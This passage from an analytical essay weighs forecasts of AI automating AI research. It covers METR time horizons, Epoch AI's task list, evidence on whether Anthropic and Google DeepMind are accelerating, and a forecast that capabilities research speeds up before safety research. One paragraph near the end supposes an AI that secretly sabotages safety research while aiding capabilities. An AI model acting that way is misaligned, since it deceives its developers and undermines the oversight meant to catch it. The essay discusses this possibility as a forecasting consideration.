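| Working without supplied feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handling several linked projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Greater speed at lower cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Task selection matters most for the third row, because benchmarks supply feedback that real projects often lack. The outside forecasters' median for that row is six times Jurkovic's, and Lifland's 80% interval runs from 0.8 to 45 months. Lifland and Jurkovic based their estimates on how much AI's RE-Bench scores fall when it can't make several attempts and keep the best. But every RE-Bench problem has a clear score, so the drop is weak evidence about work where nobody knows what a good result looks like.

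The model also assumes part of the order instead of predicting it. Each row describes a strictly harder version of the work in the row above, so AI has to master the rows in sequence. This assumption is reasonable where one ability contains another, since a system that can write software from a vague description can also write it from a precise one. It doesn't hold for coding and research judgement, because a system might pick good experiments without being able to program them.

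Their other method extends METR's time horizons. It starts from 15 minutes at 80% reliability in March 2025 and assumes a doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic's median requirement for a superhuman coder was a horizon of 1.5 working months, which is about ten doublings away. Lifland's was ten years, about 16 doublings away. At a constant pace, reaching these horizons would take 45 and 73 months. Both forecasters gave substantial weight to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, the two requirements take about 29 and 37 months, and an infinitely long horizon arrives within 45 months. The assumption about acceleration therefore affects the forecast more than the definition of the milestone does.

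After allowing for other influences, Lifland's median forecast in April 2025 was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028 and the outside group's was 2033. According to a later correction, an error in the code had moved Lifland and Jurkovic's modelled median by about nine months. In December 2025 the forecasters released a successor model that covers both when coding is automated and the acceleration afterwards. Any such model needs an estimate of how much research speeds up when coding does. In METR's formula, this depends on how easily extra code can replace other work.

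Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) criticises forecasts of this kind for "streetlighting", or extending whichever trend is easiest to measure. Fine-tuning a small model makes a good test, but AI researchers also have to do work that doesn't, such as coordinating five projects with a million lines of code and no clear measure of success. To show what the tests miss, the essay divides AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI's staff rated AI on each task from 0 (no use) to 5 (needs little or no human help).

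A list like this gives forecasters a defined set of tasks to sample from, but any share calculated from it depends on how it divides the work. Epoch AI deliberately split tasks that require research judgement more finely, because people disagree about when AI will master them. If AI has automated 30 of 60 tasks, splitting ten of the unautomated tasks in two lowers the automated share from 50% to 43%, even though neither AI nor the work has changed. The ratings are also subjective, and future AI systems might improve AI by methods that don't resemble human research.

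Monitoring a training run is one of the tasks on the list, and it doesn't fit the simple order. The OpenAI agents that Udinmwen describes succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 25% of complex programming tasks in inference. The odds of success differ by a factor of 11, so selection would have to favour success 11 times as strongly in monitoring as in programming to reverse the result. Some non-coding tasks in AI research are therefore easier for AI than some coding tasks.

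The claim is better supported if it says that AI becomes capable of work with clear results before work that needs judgement. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to choosing a new research direction because success is slow to confirm. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful. If they had judged 20 designs, that result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks was 46%, which would make the odds of success there at least five times higher.

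OpenAI's own milestones have a similar limit. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. People at the company still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Rundown AI points out that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, and that OpenAI's success charts exclude uncertain outcomes. For example, if 60% of clear outcomes were successes but a quarter of all outcomes were uncertain, the true success rate could be from 45% to 70%.

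### Has automated coding sped up AI progress?

If the rest of AI research follows coding, companies whose AI writes most of their code should start improving their models faster. The evidence from Anthropic and Google DeepMind conflicts.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR examined Anthropic between August and October 2026 through about 15 interviews with staff and a review of internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR's estimate that the pace of progress had doubled covers only well-specified tasks. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

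These figures depend on which models and benchmarks METR included. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer reduced the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier pace may have looked too slow in its own data, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case comparing it with them could hide some of its progress.

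Selection by release date has the opposite effect. Mowshowitz observes that a chart of Anthropic's public models could show a single jump with no change of pace afterwards. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. Outsiders who rely on published scores may therefore not notice an acceleration until months after it begins.

The restriction to well-specified tasks matters most for the claim about order. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work. If well-specified tasks made up half of what matters, and the pace of progress doubled on them but stayed the same on everything else, the overall pace would be 1.5 times what it was. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits the restriction and describes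 Anthropic as developing its systems twice as fast.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers must be working. If more computing power and better methods each used to contribute half of progress, doubling overall progress without faster growth in computing power requires methods to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In her simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so a threefold gain from labour alone requires nine times as much labour. She allows a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because the remaining ideas are harder to find.

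Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, notes that Anthropic's staff estimate a 12-fold gain. This is weak confirmation because METR's first trial found that developers can feel faster while working more slowly. The calculation also magnifies any error in its starting figure. If overall progress sped up only 1.4-fold, methods would have to improve 1.8 times as fast, and the first estimate of the extra labour would fall from ninefold to about threefold.

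Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its own in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

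The October report is better evidence against "the rest follows" than against "coding first", because AI was already writing the code while progress continued at its old pace. But on 29 November The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. AI's contribution may have grown since the October report, or he may have meant something less precise than a measurable change of pace. The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it relies on an index and a count of code changes.

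AI 2027 looks too slow or much too fast, depending on the evidence. Mowshowitz compares the speed of improvement on an index and thinks Anthropic's acceleration puts progress several months ahead of the scenario. Naam compares the length of tasks in messy work and calculates that the scenario's task lengths, at 80% success, are more than 110 times those that AI can manage inside OpenAI and Google. A company could be ahead on the first measure and far behind on the second if its models improved mainly at work that is easy to check.

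Anthropic has to choose between such measures for its safety policy. According to Cotra, the policy has a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In an amended share-sale filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. It therefore did not need to wait until the order of capabilities was certain before applying the policy.

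### Capabilities research before safety research

A common reason for automating AI research, which OpenAI gave in September, is that an automated researcher could also work on safety. The plan fails if AI speeds up other research first. Suppose research that makes AI more capable becomes ten times as fast in 2030, but safety research doesn't until 2032. In those two years, capabilities research would make 20 years' worth of progress at today's pace, while safety research would make two.

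A forecaster on a web forum expects AI to speed up most capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety research. The forecast covers five areas of safety research, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and five of capabilities research, such as making training more efficient. The forecaster rates each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher rating means that AI should speed up the area sooner. Each area's score is a weighted average of its ratings.

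The table averages the published ratings over the five areas in each group. Its last column shows how much each factor adds to the lead of capabilities research.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |
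| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Limited by labour, not computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| Little risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |

The weights add up to 8.6. The weighted average rating is 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities, a difference of 1.24 points. Nearly all of that difference comes from the feedback factor. Without it, the averages are 5.94 and 6.02, so capabilities still ranks higher, but by only 0.08 points.

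Comparisons between individual areas are similarly fragile. Of the 25 possible pairings of a safety area with a capabilities area, the capabilities area scores higher in 22 with all seven factors, but in only 13 without the feedback factor. If the weight on engineering were also halved, safety would lead capabilities by 6.08 to 5.87.

Changing one weight alone is less likely to reverse the order. Capabilities stay slightly ahead even with a feedback weight of zero, and the weight on labour would have to rise from 2.5 to more than 5.4 to put safety ahead. Correcting the feedback ratings alone would reverse the order only if the error were large, because the average for safety would have to rise by 4.3 points, to 7.7, which is above the current average for capabilities. But if every rating for safety were 1.25 points too low, correcting them all would put safety ahead.

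Such a shared error is possible because the ratings come partly from selected evidence. The forecaster skimmed papers, read AI-written reports on each area, and combined personal ratings with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Another Claude model also rated the balance of engineering and insight in ten papers from each area. Published papers overrepresent successful projects, and the AI raters learned from much of the same literature, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

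The direction of the error is harder to determine. Papers on training methods tend to report a number that improved, which makes feedback in capabilities research look quick and clear. They rarely describe the work of deciding whether a small improvement is worth testing in an expensive training run, and this omission would make the rating for capabilities too high. Safety papers may favour problems that someone has already turned into a measurable experiment, which would make the safety rating too high as well.

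METR's tests give one reason to doubt the forecast's safety ratings. The forecast scores evaluations of dangerous capabilities highest of the five safety areas, at 5.93, and rates the work as far more engineering than insight. Yet METR considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. AI may be able to run evaluations long before it can design good ones. If so, the forecast should split this area into at least two items.

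The developments of late 2026 are consistent with the forecast but do not test it. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers only capabilities, and a similar estimate for safety would require an agreed measure of safety progress. The forecast's feedback ratings suggest why such a measure is difficult to build. If capabilities research looks faster partly because it has an index and safety research has none, the public record will show capabilities accelerating first, regardless of which accelerates first in fact.

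The forecast also leaves out researchers moving between areas and work that AI only partly automates. It gives equal weight to areas of very different importance. An average cannot show that an early advance in one safety area might be worth more than moderate gains in all five.

### Which orders could change

If an apparent order of AI capabilities disappears when researchers change the sample of tasks, it is an artefact of measurement. The popular version of Moravec's paradox is the most likely example, and it is a poor basis for planning until someone has tested it on a fair sample.

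Other orders of capabilities are real but would change if people put their effort elsewhere. Much of the gap between capabilities and safety research seems to depend on effort in this way. The forecaster recommends turning more safety problems into measurable experiments, writing detailed research proposals that AI can carry out, and publishing notes on failed work. If these steps raised the average feedback rating for safety research by two points, the overall score for safety research would rise from 5.21 to 5.79, closing nearly half the gap. Developers could also let safety researchers use each new model for a month before using it to improve capabilities.

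Some capabilities come in a particular order for reasons that extra effort can't easily remove. Nobody can know whether a five-year policy worked until five years have passed. A robot needs more precision to grip a glass than to cross a room. A system that can complete a project from vague instructions can usually complete it from clear ones, so AI 2027's sequence of coding milestones has some support even without benchmark data.

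Sabotage could also make safety research lag. An AI system that secretly opposed its developers' aims would have a motive to do poor safety research while helping to make models more capable. The forecaster gives this risk a weight of only 0.4. If its weight were 2.5, the same as for feedback, the lead of capabilities research would double to about 2.4 points. Better feedback would help people catch the sabotage, but subsidizing safety research would not by itself make a hostile system cooperate.

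AI's progress in coding before the rest of AI research has two causes. Coding has a natural advantage because a computer can run the result at once, and developers have also spent heavily on it. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Data from a company that had spent as much on teaching AI to choose experiments as on coding would help separate the two causes.

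### Whether to plan around an order

People have to decide what to prepare for first, even when the evidence is poor. Suppose a government can build defences against one AI capability this year and another next year, and will be exposed for a year if it picks the wrong one first. Tossing a coin gives it a 50% chance of exposure, and following an ordering claim that is right 60% of the time reduces this to 40%. The gain is modest, but the government loses nothing by using the claim if it had to choose anyway.

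Claims about order can also be more reliable than the dates attached to them, because an error that affects both kinds of work equally shifts the dates but not the order. Some claims are useful even if they turn out to be wrong. The forecast about safety research is partly meant to get people to change the order, so it would succeed if they did. Lifland and Jurkovic defend their use of intuition by arguing that there is too little evidence to settle the matter by extending trends. That justifies making a forecast, but not treating its median year as a deadline.

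Narayanan would rather not rely on such predictions. In AI as Normal Technology he argues that new technology spreads slowly enough for people to adapt after they see it working. Factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity. Waymo began testing driverless cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, so governments had plenty of time to plan compensation for drivers, but they did little planning. On this view, policymakers should prepare for technologies that already exist, and a better forecast of the next one would mostly distract them.

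His advice fits household robots and office jobs well. A government that watches which robots are entering commercial use will probably have years to respond before most homes or workplaces have one. If it has support ready for both plumbers and lawyers, it doesn't need to know which will be affected first.

The argument that capabilities take time to spread fits AI research much less well, because a developer can use a new model as soon as it works. The Rundown AI notes that leading labs don't have to wait for customers to adopt their models. Anthropic's pace appears to have doubled within about a year, and the clearest evidence came from models that the public had not seen. If the organisation building the next model were the first to use a new capability, governments that waited for it to spread would have no time to prepare. They would need access to developers' internal measurements,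 including those for work that is hard to score. They would also need safeguards that do not depend on coding ability arriving first.
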